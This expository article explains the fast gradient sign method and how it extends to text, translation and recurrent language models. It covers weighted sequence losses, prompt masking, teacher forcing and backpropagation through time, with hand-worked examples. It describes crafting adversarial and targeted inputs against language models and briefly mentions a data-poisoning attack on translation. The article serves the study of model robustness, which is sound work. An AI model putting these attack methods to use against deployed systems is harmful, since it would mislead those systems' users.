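# The fast gradient sign method applied to text and sequence models

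## Adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method and sequence models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern, calculated from the classifier's weights and too weak for a viewer to see. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-line formula for calculating such patterns. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it and tested it on image classifiers. Models that read and write text also have the losses and gradients that the method uses, but only parts of it carry over to them.

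Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial example must differ only slightly from a natural input. Goodfellow, who coined the term, wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that it has no standard definition and that he had come to prefer a broad one, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a clean input and whether or not the attempt works. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also adopts that definition, on the ground that what matters is the adversary who supplied the input. The narrow definition, a small change to a natural input, is still used, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). FGSM fits the narrow definition because it starts from a given input and limits how far each number in it may change.

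### Deriving the sign step

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns a probability for each label. Its loss J is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce J, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase J. It uses the gradient g = ∇ₓJ, whose entry gᵢ is the rate at which J changes with xᵢ. Backpropagation computes g in one backward pass.

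Call the change to the input η. For a small change, the loss is roughly linear in it:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

(Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that they linearise around the current value of the parameters, which can confuse a reader, since the parameters stay fixed and x moves. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) states it as an expansion around the input.)

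The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. The number ε is the perturbation budget. This limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can solve the problem one coordinate at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Therefore

η = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

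That gain is a first-order estimate. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the actual gain in loss differs from the estimate by terms of order ε², and that no other change within the budget beats the sign step by more than that order. The sign step is therefore close to optimal when ε is tiny, but the result guarantees little for larger ε.

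The method uses the sign of the gradient because it caps the largest change to any coordinate (the max norm). This cap confines η to a box, and a linear function takes its highest value in a box at a corner. If the attacker caps the Euclidean length of η instead, η is confined to a ball, and the best step is η = εg/‖g‖, which points along the gradient and increases the linear function by ε‖g‖. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives both steps from one formula that covers a family of norms. At the opposite end of the family from the max norm, the cap applies to the sum of the absolute changes, and the best step changes only the coordinate with the steepest gradient.

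For example, let g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1. The sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.071. The Euclidean step is about (0.093, −0.037, 0.002), with a predicted gain of 0.054. The third coordinate hardly affects the loss, yet the sign step moves it as far as the first. The sign step gains more only because it is longer. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) gives its Euclidean length as ε√n, which is 0.17 here. A Euclidean step of that length would gain 0.093.

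All this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The attack described so far is untargeted and raises the loss on the correct answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer and steps against the gradient to lower the loss on that answer.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the sign step with a smaller step size, recalculating the gradient each time and bringing the total change back within the budget. This lets it follow a curved loss surface, which a single step cannot do. Mehouachi and Jabari describe networks that learn to resist FGSM during training but still fail against PGD.

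### Many small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum, w·x, to explain why an invisible change to each pixel can matter. The step ε·sign(w) raises the sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for an input of n numbers and an average absolute weight of m. The rise therefore grows with n, even though the limit on the change to each number stays the same. At ε = 0.007, the sum can rise by about 21m for a small colour picture of 3,072 numbers and by about 1,050m for one of 150,528 numbers, provided that the average absolute weight does not shrink as the input grows. Random noise of the same size does not raise the sum on average, because its contributions are as often negative as positive.

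From this, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Engineers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train, but these components also let many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) reported high error rates for several image classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shallow softmax classifier (one layer of weighted sums) misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional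 maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. The paper's panda example used GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, and an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image can record.

The digits and the panda are not quite the same kind of evidence. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, ran FGSM against a small convolutional network on MNIST and watched its accuracy fall from 98.7% to 90.6% at ε = 0.1 and to 32.5% at ε = 0.25. The changes began to show at 0.15, although people could still read the digits at 0.3. So the MNIST figures concern changes that a viewer sees and discounts; only the panda is invisible. (Goodfellow and colleagues defended the large budget by pointing out that MNIST pixels are essentially either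 ink or no ink.)

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size here. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) reports that training maxout networks on FGSM examples reduced their error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control experiment, training with random changes of ±ε per pixel instead left the error rate at 86.2%.

Networks trained in the ordinary way are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a set of attacks stronger than FGSM, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

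### Testing the linear explanation

FGSM's success on images does not establish its inventors' linear explanation of why it works. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a direct way to check this explanation. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides input space into a huge number of regions. It is exactly linear within each region and changes slope at the borders. Their algorithm finds every border that a given straight line crosses. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region.

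The line from an original image to its FGSM counterpart crossed many linear regions, and more per unit of length than a line in a random direction did. For normally trained networks on one of the two image sets, the median ratio between these two densities was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. This alone is modest evidence against linearity, because about a quarter of the lines showed no excess and neighbouring regions might have almost the same slope. To address the second problem, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradients directly. Along the way to the FGSM image, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average, which makes it hard to describe the networks as roughly linear there.

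More recent measurements support only part of the original account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the surfaces in input space where a classifier switches from one label to another, again on CIFAR-10. They found that these surfaces curve more in adversarial directions than in random ones, which counts against the linear explanation. They also found that the nearest surface stays close to an image across dozens of independent directions at once, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' separate claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than rare pockets. Salvatore and colleagues argue more simply that if linearity were the full explanation, iterated attacks should not do so much better than one step.

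In Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests, networks that had learned to resist attacks were *more* linear, with up to five times fewer regions along the same line. The formula for the gain partly explains this surprising result. The gain depends on the sum of the |gᵢ|, which measures how steep the loss is, and a linear function can be almost flat. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is, but this measure probably confuses linearity with steepness.

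Researchers have not agreed on a replacement explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, the way a network packs more features into its internal vectors than those vectors have dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends along nearly all the dimensions of image space (about 3,060 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10), so any image lies close to every class. For someone who only wants to use FGSM, the main issue is step length, because the gradient gives a good direction but poorly predicts how much the loss will rise over a long step. Steps in text tend to be long because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token.

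### Tokens, embeddings and the models that use them

A token is the unit of text a model reads, which may be a character, a word or a piece of a word. The vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, often tens of thousands long, and the model receives each token as its position in that list. These positions are only labels, and a small difference between two positions doesn't mean that the tokens are similar. The first layer therefore looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of perhaps several hundred real numbers learned in training. All values after the lookup are continuous, and the loss has a gradient with respect to every number in every embedding.

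At the other end the model produces logits, one raw score zᵢ for each possible output token (or for each label, if the model sorts reviews by sentiment or news by topic). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second answer is correct, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. A model that writes text makes a prediction like this at every output position, and its loss is a weighted average of the cross-entropies at those positions.

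A recurrent network combines the tokens by reading them in order and keeping a running summary, the hidden state h. At step t it computes hₜ from the current embedding and the previous state hₜ₋₁, using the same weights at every step. Plain recurrent networks have trouble retaining information over many steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a memory cell with gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1, computed at each step, that set how much of the old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result passes to the rest of the network. The cell adds new content to the old memory, so a signal can pass through many steps with little distortion. Goodfellow and colleagues listed LSTMs, along with ReLU and maxout units, among the models deliberately designed to be linear. Their argument therefore covered recurrent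 networks, although they tested the attack on images.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. It generates text by choosing one, appending it and repeating the calculation. Translation also needs the source sentence as input. In the classic encoder-decoder design, an encoder turns the source into vectors, and a decoder, which is a language model with access to those vectors, writes the translation. Early versions used LSTMs for both parts. Most current models are transformers, in which each position draws directly on other positions instead of relying on a state passed along step by step. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient at the embeddings for both LSTMs and transformers.

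### What images have and text lacks

The gradient alone is not enough to produce an adversarial text, because an embedding shifted by a sign step almost never coincides with the embedding of any real token. The problem is far milder for images. An 8-bit image has 256 ordered, closely spaced brightness levels, so x + ε·sign(g) is still an image after a little rounding. Rounding can still erase a small perturbation. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the panda perturbation is smaller than one brightness level, so a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it.

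Images can also be changed in ways that viewers overlook. Nobody notices if every pixel gets brighter by 1/255, but language has no unit that small. Readers see a single wrong letter as a typing error, and a different word may change the meaning of the text and therefore its correct label. For example, if an attack turns "a good film" into "a bad film", a sentiment classifier that switches from positive to negative is correct.

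## Weighted cross-entropy over a sequence of logits

FGSM differentiates a single number, such as a sentiment classifier's loss on the label. A model that writes a 20-token translation has 20 cross-entropies, one for each output position, so the attacker has to combine them. The usual combination is the weighted average also used as the training loss. The attacker decides which output positions count and which tokens the loss treats as correct, and both choices can change the attack.

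The sequence_loss function in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, computes weighted cross-entropy from three arrays. The logits have the shape batch × length × vocabulary, where a batch is a group of sequences that the model processes together. They contain one raw score for every possible token at every output position of every sequence. The targets have the shape batch × length and contain the labelled token for each position. The weights have the same shape as the targets and set how much each position counts. For two sequences of five positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 300,000 logits, ten targets and ten weights.

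If pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled token at position t, the cross-entropy there is CEₜ = −ln pₜ, and the sequence loss is

L = (w₁·CE₁ + w₂·CE₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

By default the function pools all sequences of the batch in this average and returns a single number, the average loss per token. (A later version, TensorFlow's *tfa.seq2seq.sequence_loss*, belongs to an add-on package that has stopped development, but other libraries calculate the same average.)

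### A small model to calculate with

A model small enough for hand calculation makes the formula concrete. It reads one word at a time and after each word outputs one of two symbols, A or B. Its vocabulary has four words, with these embeddings: good (1, 0.2), fine (0.6, −0.4), dull (−0.7, 0.3) and the (0, 0). Its hidden state is a single number that starts at h₀ = 0 and follows the rule

hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + u·eₜ, with u = (1, −0.5)

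where eₜ is the embedding of word t, and u·eₜ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. So "good" adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the state, "fine" adds 0.8, "dull" subtracts 0.85 and "the" adds nothing, while half of the old state carries over. The output logits are hₜ for A and −hₜ for B. Softmax turns them into a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2hₜ)) for A, which exceeds one half whenever the state is positive. The correct label is A at every position.

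For the input "good the fine", the model calculates:

| Position | Word | State hₜ | Probability of A | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0.9 | 0.858 | 0.153 |
| 2 | the | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.45 | 0.711 | 0.341 |
| 3 | fine | 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.025 | 0.886 | 0.121 |

With equal weights, the sequence loss is 0.205. The model predicts all three positions correctly, but its prediction after "the" has the lowest probability because the state has decayed and "the" added nothing to it.

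### Padding, averages and sums

Sequences in a batch differ in length, but the arrays that hold them are rectangular, so software fills out the shorter sequences with a padding token. The weights then act as a mask, with 1 for each real position and 0 for padding. If "good the fine" shares a batch with a sentence of five words, its weights are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and its loss remains 0.205.

Omitting the mask changes the attack as well as the loss. Suppose that the padding token has the embedding (0, 0) and that its label is also A. The state keeps halving, the two extra positions have losses of 0.307 and 0.469, and the average rises to 0.278. More than half of the total loss now comes from the padding positions, and the perturbation is also computed to increase the loss there. Masking the padding but dividing by five instead of three gives the wrong loss, 0.123, but leaves the FGSM step unchanged.

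FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and multiplying the loss L by a positive constant scales the whole gradient without changing any signs. Summing the cross-entropies of a sequence therefore gives the same step as averaging them. Pooling a whole batch into L doesn't change the step either, as long as the model processes the sequences independently, because the embeddings of one sequence then affect only that sequence's losses.

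Libraries differ in whether they sum or average the loss by default. TensorFlow's sequence loss function averages, while *tfa.seq2seq.SequenceLoss*, a version of it for training code, has the summing options switched on. Texar-PyTorch's *Loss Functions* sums over positions and averages over the batch. OpenNMT, a translation toolkit, returns the total and the numbers to divide it by separately. Despite its name, TensorFlow's sum_over_timesteps option divides by the number of positions with nonzero weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, it divides by 2, while the averaging option divides by 1.5.

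The scale of the loss does matter when an attack uses more than the signs of the gradient. Multiplying L by a constant multiplies a step proportional to the raw gradient by the same constant, and also changes L's weight relative to any other terms in the objective. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023), an attack on translation models, combines the averaged translation loss with one term for similarity to the original sentence and another for fluency. Summing the loss over a 30-token translation instead would give it 30 times as much weight relative to the other two terms.

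Changing the *relative* weights is another matter. Suppose that raising one coordinate of an embedding increases the loss at one output position at a rate of 0.3 and decreases it at another position at a rate of 0.2. With equal weights the average rises at a rate of 0.05, and FGSM moves the coordinate by +ε. If the other position has twice the weight, the rate is (0.3 − 0.4)/3, or about −0.033, and FGSM moves the coordinate by −ε. A modest change in the weights has reversed the whole step for that coordinate. (This can't happen in the small model with label A throughout, because a change that raises one state never lowers a later one.)

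Users moving from TensorFlow to PyTorch will find that the weight argument of *CrossEntropyLoss* holds one number for each class (here, each token in the vocabulary), not one for each position. To weight positions individually, a user can request a separate loss for each position and compute the weighted average by hand. Setting a position's label to a reserved value, −100 by default, excludes that position from both the loss and the gradient.

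### Whose labels go into the loss

The obvious labels for an untargeted attack are the reference ones, such as the correct sentiment or a human translation of the sentence. With these labels, however, a one-step attack can raise the model's accuracy instead of lowering it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and mixed FGSM examples into the training data. The trained network correctly labelled 76.6% of clean test images, but 88.7% of the images that FGSM had altered by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

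Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM calculates its perturbation from the true label by a simple and predictable rule, so a network that has been trained on many such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them. This is easiest to see with two labels, where the sign step for one is the exact reverse of the step for the other. When they trained and tested with steps towards the network's least likely label, which don't use the true label, accuracy fell from 77.3% on clean images to 73.4% on altered ones at the same budget. The effect also vanished under iterated attacks, whose perturbations are more varied.

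Label leaking arises in networks trained on such examples, so FGSM can still use the reference labels against an ordinary model. For robustness tests in general, Kurakin and colleagues recommended using the label that the model predicts on the clean input, so that the perturbation can leak information only about that prediction. Using predicted labels in training helped little. Under ordinary FGSM with a budget of 2 levels, a network trained that way had 43.2% accuracy, against 40.7% for one without any adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports later work that attributed even the good results of one-step training mainly to gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing to adversarial examples that still exist.

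For a model that generates text, using the model's own output as the target has the further advantage that the attacker needs no human translation. However, raising the loss on that output tests only whether the model can be made to write something different, whereas raising the loss on the reference tests whether it can be made to write something wrong. The new translation may even be better if the original was poor.

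In a targeted attack the labels are the output that the attacker wants, and the sign of the step flips:

x − ε·sign(∇ₓL), where L uses the target labels

In the small model, an attacker who wants the output B B B starts from a loss of 1.788 on those labels and tries to bring it down. The target need not cover the whole sequence, because the weights can single out the tokens that matter. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) uses such a loss to make a translation model render "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". It calculates the cross-entropy of "hot coffee" alone within the translation of "I want iced coffee" and ignores the words around it. (That work tampers with training data instead of inputs, but the loss has the same form.)

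### Prompts and the language model's own text

In a language model the prompt and the answer form one sequence, and at each position the label is the next token. The targets are therefore the text itself, shifted by one place. NVIDIA's *Source code for losses.sequence_loss* (2018) has an option for this shift. Suppose that the prompt is "The film was", that the model continues with "a delight", and that an attacker who may change the prompt wants to prevent that answer. The loss should then look like this:

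| Last token read | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The | film | 0 |
| film | was | 0 |
| was | a | 1 |
| a | delight | 1 |

The prompt's own tokens get a weight of 0 as labels. Otherwise, the attack could raise L by making the prompt improbable, say by replacing "film" with a word that rarely follows "The", without necessarily changing the answer. The labels would also change with every edit, because the label after "The" is whatever token the attacker puts there.

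The row for "was" keeps its weight, even though "was" belongs to the prompt, because the logits at that position predict "a", the first token of the answer. Setting the weight to 0 at every prompt token is an easy mistake, and it drops "a" from the loss. The mask applies only to outputs, so the embeddings of "The", "film" and "was", which the attacker perturbs, still receive a gradient from the losses on "a" and "delight".

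The attacker keeps the answer's labels fixed throughout the attack. If the attacker regenerated them from the altered prompt after every step, an iterated attack would start raising the loss on the new, wrong answer as soon as the answer changed, and could push the model back to "a delight".

### Teacher forcing

During translation, a decoder receives its own previous tokens as input. The loss is normally measured with teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the reference tokens instead, regardless of what it would have generated. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits Williams and Zipser (1989) for this method.

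It can look like an arbitrary shortcut, but *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that it follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole output is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

CE₁ + CE₂ + … = −ln(probability of the whole reference, given the input)

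With equal weights, L is this quantity divided by the number of tokens. In the small model, the probability of A A A is 0.858 × 0.711 × 0.886 = 0.54, and −ln 0.54 divided by 3 gives 0.205 again. (The small model doesn't read its own outputs, so teacher forcing changes nothing there.)

Raising L thus lowers the probability that the model produces exactly the reference. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) chooses altered source sentences by this criterion, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the average of L over the tokens of the translation. Teacher forcing makes L fast to compute because the decoder's inputs are known in advance, so a transformer can process all positions at once. It also avoids selecting tokens between the input and the loss, which would block the gradient.

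However, an output can differ from the reference and still be good. *TeaForN* (2020) notes that teacher forcing treats all tokens other than the reference token as equally bad. If the reference has "film" and an attack makes the model prefer "movie", the loss at that position may rise from 0.1 to 3 even though the translation is still correct.

The average loss can also stay low when an attack changes the output. Suppose a reference has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers the first to 0.45 while a rival token there rises to 0.5. The losses are now 0.80, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11, with an average of only 0.28. But a model that always writes its most probable token will now begin with the rival. The three low losses assume the correct first token, so they don't measure how the model continues after the rival. It may produce a fair translation with one odd word, or the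 rest of its output may be completely different from the reference.

Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. The model sees only correct prefixes in training but has to continue from its own mistakes in use, so early mistakes can compound. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (2018) argues that a model can't be expected to cope with prefixes unlike those it trained on. For an attacker, the loss after the first error is a poor guide to what the model will write, whether it is high or low, and a high L doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. The only reliable check is to let the model write freely from the altered input and judge the text.

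Putting that judgement into the loss would be neater. *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022) describes training methods that let the model generate freely and then score the whole output, for instance by reinforcement learning, but notes that many tasks have no well-established score of this kind.

### How a large loss can mislead

Even if the decoder's inputs are fixed, the average loss can be higher for an attack that changes fewer tokens. For example, three output tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a loss of 0.105. If one attack leaves two of these probabilities alone and lowers the third to 0.000001, the average loss becomes (0.105 + 0.105 + 13.816)/3 = 4.68. If another attack lowers all three to 0.4, the average loss is 0.92. The first attack's loss is about five times as high, but it changes only one token, while the second changes all three if another token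 has a probability above 0.4 at each position.

The problem is that −ln p has no upper limit, so a token that the model already gets wrong can keep adding to the loss. Such a token also has more influence on the attack, because the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the labelled token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and nearly 1 when p is close to 0.

Researchers have measured the damage in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on, and an attack also has to combine many outputs in one loss. *SegPGD* (2022) splits the loss between pixels the model labels correctly and pixels it gets wrong, so that an attacker can weight them differently. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) tried the simplest weighting, a mask that gives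 wrong pixels a weight of 0. In the sequence loss, this means wₜ is 1 while the labelled token is the model's top choice and 0 otherwise.

In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared six such losses, each with the same optimiser and 300 steps. Plain cross-entropy came last in nearly all of their 21 settings. Against a network trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 12/255, plain cross-entropy left 53.1% of pixels correct, while the masked loss left 31.5%. At 4/255 the two were about equal (89.0% and 89.2%). The choice of loss mattered most when the budget was large enough to flip many outputs.

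Matyasko and colleagues proposed a family of losses with an upper limit. One of its simplest members is 1 − p. For the three tokens above, this loss is 0.40 for the attack on a single token and 0.60 for the attack on all three, while cross-entropy ranks the two attacks in the opposite order. No member of the family was best in every setting, so their attack changes which member it uses as it runs.

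Pixels are only a partial guide to tokens, because a wrong pixel label doesn't affect the next one, whereas a wrong first token can change everything a decoder writes after it. Concentrating on one early token may therefore be a sound plan against a translation model. Tokens that are already wrong are also hardly a problem for a single FGSM step. If the labels are the model's own top choices, every position starts out correct, so the mask changes nothing until the second step. But the gradient weights positions unevenly from the first step. In the small model, the values of 1 − p are 0.142, 0.289 and 0.114, so the position after "the" accounts for 53% of their sum.

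Cross-entropy can also be misleading at a single position, because it depends only on the labelled token's probability and not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If the labelled token has probability 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the labelled token is still the most likely. If the labelled token has 0.45 and the others have 0.50 and 0.05, the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the output changes. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) constructs a classifier for which the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy leaves the predicted label correct, even though another perturbation within the same budget changes it. Some attacks therefore use a margin loss, which compares the labelled token's logit with the highest logit among the other tokens.

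## The gradient through a recurrent network

To take an FGSM step on text, an attacker needs the gradient of the sequence loss with respect to each input embedding. In a recurrent network, the first word of a sentence affects every hidden state, so it can influence the loss at every output position. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backward from these losses through the hidden states to the embeddings.

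### Unrolling

A diagram of a recurrent network contains a loop, because the state that comes out of one step goes back in at the next. The chain rule doesn't work directly on a loop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the loop by unfolding (or unrolling) the network. They started from the rule hₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, w), where xₜ is the input at step t, w stands for the weights and φ is the function that the network computes at each step. Substituting the same rule for the earlier state, again and again, gives for three steps:

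h₃ = φ(φ(φ(h₀, x₁, w), x₂, w), x₃, w)

An unrolled recurrent network is a layered network with one layer per token, where a new input enters at each layer and all layers share the same weights. *Backpropagation Through Time*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, credits Werbos (1990) with the procedure of the same name, which unrolls the network and then applies the chain rule as usual. Training sums the gradients for each shared weight over all its copies. An attacker, who needs the gradient for each input, can skip this sum because each input enters at only one step.

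If a word such as "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences use the same row of the embedding table, and training adds their gradients together. The attacker should instead take the gradient at the vectors after the lookup, which gives a separate gradient for each occurrence, so the attack can change one "the" without changing the other.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that FGSM applies to any recurrent network with a differentiable loss and continuous inputs. They point out that Goodfellow's group had already used it on a Boltzmann machine with recurrent connections, though only for inputs of a fixed size. Embeddings meet the requirement for continuous inputs, but tokens don't.

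### From the logits to the embeddings

Backpropagation starts at the logits zₜ. Let pₜ now stand for the whole list of probabilities at position t, and let yₜ be a list of the same length with 1 for the labelled token and 0 for every other token. The derivative of the sequence loss is then

∂L/∂zₜ = (wₜ/Σw)(pₜ − yₜ)

where Σw is the sum of the weights. The entry for the labelled token is negative and all others are positive, so the loss rises when the labelled token's logit falls or another token's logit rises.

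The output layer turns this error into a gradient at the state hₜ, which can be called dₜ. It covers only the output at position t. The state also affects all later outputs through the next state, so the full state gradient δₜ has another term:

δₜ = dₜ + (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ)ᵀ δₜ₊₁

The raised T transposes a matrix. If the state is a single number, the formula is plain multiplication. The calculation starts at the last position, which has no later state, and works backwards. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses separate symbols for the error that reaches a state from the current loss term and the error accumulated through all future states.

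The gradient at the embedding of token s is gₛ = (∂hₛ/∂eₛ)ᵀ δₛ. It is a sum with one term for each output position from s to the end. Earlier outputs contribute nothing because the network computed them before it processed token s. In an encoder-decoder translation model, the decoder starts generating output after the encoder has processed the whole source sentence, so every output position contributes to the gradient at every source token.

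### An FGSM step in the small model

The small model's state follows hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + u·eₜ with u = (1, −0.5), and its logits are hₜ for A and −hₜ for B. For "good the fine", with label A at every step and equal weights, the loss was 0.205.

At the first position, the model gives A a probability of 0.858 and B a probability of 0.142. The error at the logits is (0.858 − 1)/3 = −0.047 for A and 0.142/3 = 0.047 for B. Raising the state slightly raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, so the direct gradient is −0.047 − 0.047, or −0.095 without intermediate rounding. The other positions work the same way, and each step back multiplies the later gradient by 0.5.

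| Position | Word | From its own output | From later outputs | State gradient | Embedding gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | −0.095 | 0.5 × −0.231 = −0.115 | −0.210 | (−0.210, 0.105) |
| 2 | the | −0.193 | 0.5 × −0.076 = −0.038 | −0.231 | (−0.231, 0.115) |
| 3 | fine | −0.076 | 0 | −0.076 | (−0.076, 0.038) |

More than half of the gradient at "good" comes from later outputs. Of the three words, the gradient is largest at "The" because the model's prediction was least confident there.

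The gradient's signs are (−, +) at all three positions. With ε = 0.1, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from the first coordinate of each embedding and adds 0.1 to the second. For example, "good" moves from (1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.3). Each word now adds 0.15 less to the state, and the states fall to 0.75, 0.225 and 0.7625. The cross-entropies become 0.201, 0.493 and 0.197, so the sequence loss rises from 0.205 to 0.297.

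The first-order estimate of this rise, ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, is 0.078, while the actual rise is 0.092. The estimate is too low because cross-entropy becomes steeper as the labelled token loses probability. The curvature helps the attacker in this model, but a larger network's loss can also curve the other way.

Despite the higher loss, all three states are still positive and the model still outputs A A A. A sign step needs ε just above 0.2 to make the second state negative, which changes the output to A B A.

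If the attacker sets the weights to (0, 0, 1) so that only the last output counts, the state gradients become −0.057, −0.114 and −0.228. The last word now has the largest gradient instead of the smallest. But the signs haven't changed, because every label is still A, so FGSM takes the same step. If the second label were B (with equal weights again), the contributions to the state gradient at "good" would be −0.095, +0.237 and −0.019. They sum to +0.123, so FGSM would move "good" in the opposite direction.

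### Vanishing gradients

Backpropagating a contribution over k steps multiplies it by k factors of the form ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ. In the small model each factor is 0.5, so about one millionth of the contribution remains after 20 steps. Another chapter titled *Backpropagation Through Time*, from university course notes, traces the discovery of this problem to Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis.

In larger networks the factors are matrices. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when their product must vanish. Each factor combines the recurrent weight matrix W with the slopes of the activation function, which are at most 1 for tanh and at most 1/4 for the sigmoid. If W can stretch a vector only by less than 1 (for tanh) or less than 4 (for the sigmoid), every step back shrinks the gradient, and old contributions decay exponentially. (They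 state the condition in terms of W's largest eigenvalue, but the proof uses its largest stretch, which can be greater.)

A larger W allows the gradient to explode but doesn't guarantee it, since the slopes may be far below their maximum. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product more loosely, as contracting or expanding according to whether these norms stay below or above 1. Exploding gradients are less of a problem for FGSM than for training, because FGSM keeps only the sign of each component. The usual remedy in training, proposed by Pascanu and colleagues, is to scale down any gradient whose norm is too large. This doesn't change an FGSM step.

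Engineers introduced the LSTM largely to keep gradients from vanishing. It only slows their decay, although Papernot and colleagues wrote that it prevents the problem in training. Along the memory cell, each step back multiplies the gradient by the forget gate, the number that sets how much old memory stays. A gate of 0.99 preserves 37% of the gradient over 100 steps, while a gate of 0.95 preserves 0.6%.

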